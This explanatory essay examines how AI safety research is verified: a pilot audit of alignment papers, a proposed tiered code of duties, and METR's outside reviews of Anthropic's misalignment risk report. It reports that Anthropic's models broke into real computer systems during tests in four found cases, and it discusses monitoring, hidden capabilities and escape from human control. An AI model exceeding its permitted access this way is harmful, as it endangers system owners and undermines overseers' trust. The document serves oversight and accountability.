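| What the paper contained | Papers out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Adequate disclosure of materials | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 | 0–27.8% |
| Discussion of remaining risk or limitations | 9 | 59.6–98.2% |
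| Complete reporting | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |

Navaie did all the coding, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The intervals are also wide. When none of *n* papers has a feature, the upper limit that Navaie uses is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96,

which is 27.8 per cent for ten papers. Even if a quarter of all alignment papers cited independent verification, a sample of ten would contain none about 6 per cent of the time. A full study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way. If it also finds none, the upper limit will fall to about 11 per cent.

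The zero is also less damning than it looks because Navaie counted a paper only if it cited a replication, audit or attack by outsiders, and other teams usually replicate a study after its publication. The original psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration repeated would have failed the same criterion. To find out how often anyone checks alignment research, someone would have to search for later replications of each paper.

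The audit of eight papers has different weaknesses. Navaie chose them as illustrations, and a second person scored only three. The two scorers agreed on 20 of 24 scores, and Navaie reports a weighted kappa of 0.79. On this measure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. If all four disagreements were by one point, two more like them would have lowered kappa to just under 0.7. Two people can therefore apply the rubric similarly, at least when both work with its author.

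All eight papers scored 0 on uncertainty, although nine of the ten in the pilot discussed limitations. These results are consistent because the pilot required only a substantive discussion, while the rubric requires a structured one. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages are between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups. A team can earn a 1 by checking its own work, so those averages don't show that outsiders checked anything.

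### Whether the code would discourage early work

A researcher might drop a half-formed idea if they first had to preregister it and submit it to a hostile replication. Navaie acknowledges that strict rules could deter exploration and says the effect needs study. Meanwhile, the code scales researchers' duties to how people will use a claim.

| Tier | Kind of claim | Minimum duties |
|---|---|---|
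| T0 | Early ideas and hypotheses | Label conjectures, keep a light register of uncertainties, and disclose conflicts of interest |
| T1 | Experimental claims used to steer research | A preregistration or analysis plan, full reporting of null results, and a replication package |
| T2 | Claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe or deception | Independent verification, a red-team report, use of the disclosure levels, and an audit of uncertainty |
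| T3 | Claims used to justify releasing a system or making policy | All eight principles, apart from documented exceptions for dangerous information |

T0 requires very little. Dufay could have met it in the 1730s by adding a few lines to each report on his electrical experiments. T1 is more likely to cause trouble because it seems to cover much of the exploratory work on trained models, which researchers often do to decide what to study next. An interpretability team doing this work has no analysis plan to register. If the code has no option for labeling work as exploratory, the team may invent predictions to fill in the form, as psychologists did.

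A claim can also change tier after publication. Suppose a team publishes a rough deception-detection method at T0, and two years later a developer cites it as a reason to release a model. The developer is now basing a T3 decision on T0 evidence. The team may have moved on, so it would make sense for the developer to pay for the missing verification.

Researchers might also understate their claims to stay in a lower tier. Navaie proposes a lottery to choose which T2 and T3 claims outsiders will verify, so that a company can't pick its own test cases. But a company could avoid the lottery by presenting its result as T1, unless someone else assigns the tier.

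Any company that adopts the code alone pays for checks that its competitors skip. Navaie therefore proposes that conferences and journals require these checks for T2 and T3 claims, that funders spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent results, and that regulators build similar requirements into their rules. The first proposal depends on researchers wanting to publish in those venues, and many in AI safety don't.

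### Forums, preprints and journals

AI safety researchers often post their work on LessWrong or the more selective Alignment Forum, or release it as a preprint before formal review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that this has cut the field off from people who could correct it. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the established conferences. Writers must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, even if they work on alignment professionally. The field also depends heavily on a few funders with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

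David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says researchers outside universities give three reasons for avoiding academic venues: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they are too busy. The first reason supports Transformer's argument, since people who talk only to their collaborators will rarely hear from someone who rejects their assumptions.

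The researchers' best reply is that formal review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time at the frontier of AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to spend on writing. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research group FAR.AI, pointed out that people have usually seen a conference's big papers online before it starts. Machine learning researchers in general share papers this way, so preprints alone don't explain AI safety's isolation.

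The delay is a good reason to share results before journal publication, but the field still needs outside criticism, which can come afterwards. Peer reviewers don't usually rerun experiments, and chemists who reviewed the same proposal agreed only weakly about its merits. A forum post could satisfy Navaie's fourth principle without a journal if it included the code and data and a paid team tried to refute the result. Funders are better placed than conferences to arrange this because AI safety researchers need their money. But funders would have to hire some checkers from outside the field's usual circle, or the same few people would be paying for both the research and its criticism.

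### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders have begun to check some of the claims that matter most. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives a chain of eight claims about whether its models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report concludes that the risk is low. Anthropic had called it very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

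Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

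The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could therefore find gaps in the argument but could not establish whether the models were aligned. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Under Navaie's rubric, a 2 for independent verification requires a replication or a structured attack, so a critique of a document probably wouldn't earn one. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by contrast, the evaluators also obtained unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation.

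More access would not have solved the whole problem because, as Ajeya Cotra of METR points out, nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers companies' current claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to focus on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. High stakes justify demanding verification, but the field is too immature to have a reliable test, which limits what Navaie's code can achieve.

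Deep access and public evidence are also hard to provide together. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive unpublished data, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other AI developers. This resembles Navaie's L2, in which approved outsiders can examine the evidence and everyone else must defer to them.

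Even preparing for an outside check can uncover mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR then found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

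Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The October review was critical enough to suggest that social ties hadn't kept the reviewers from speaking up, but readers can't tell what a team with weaker ties would have concluded from the same document. Anthropic would find it harder to turn away a government inspector with a legal right of entry, but the inspector would have no better test for misalignment.
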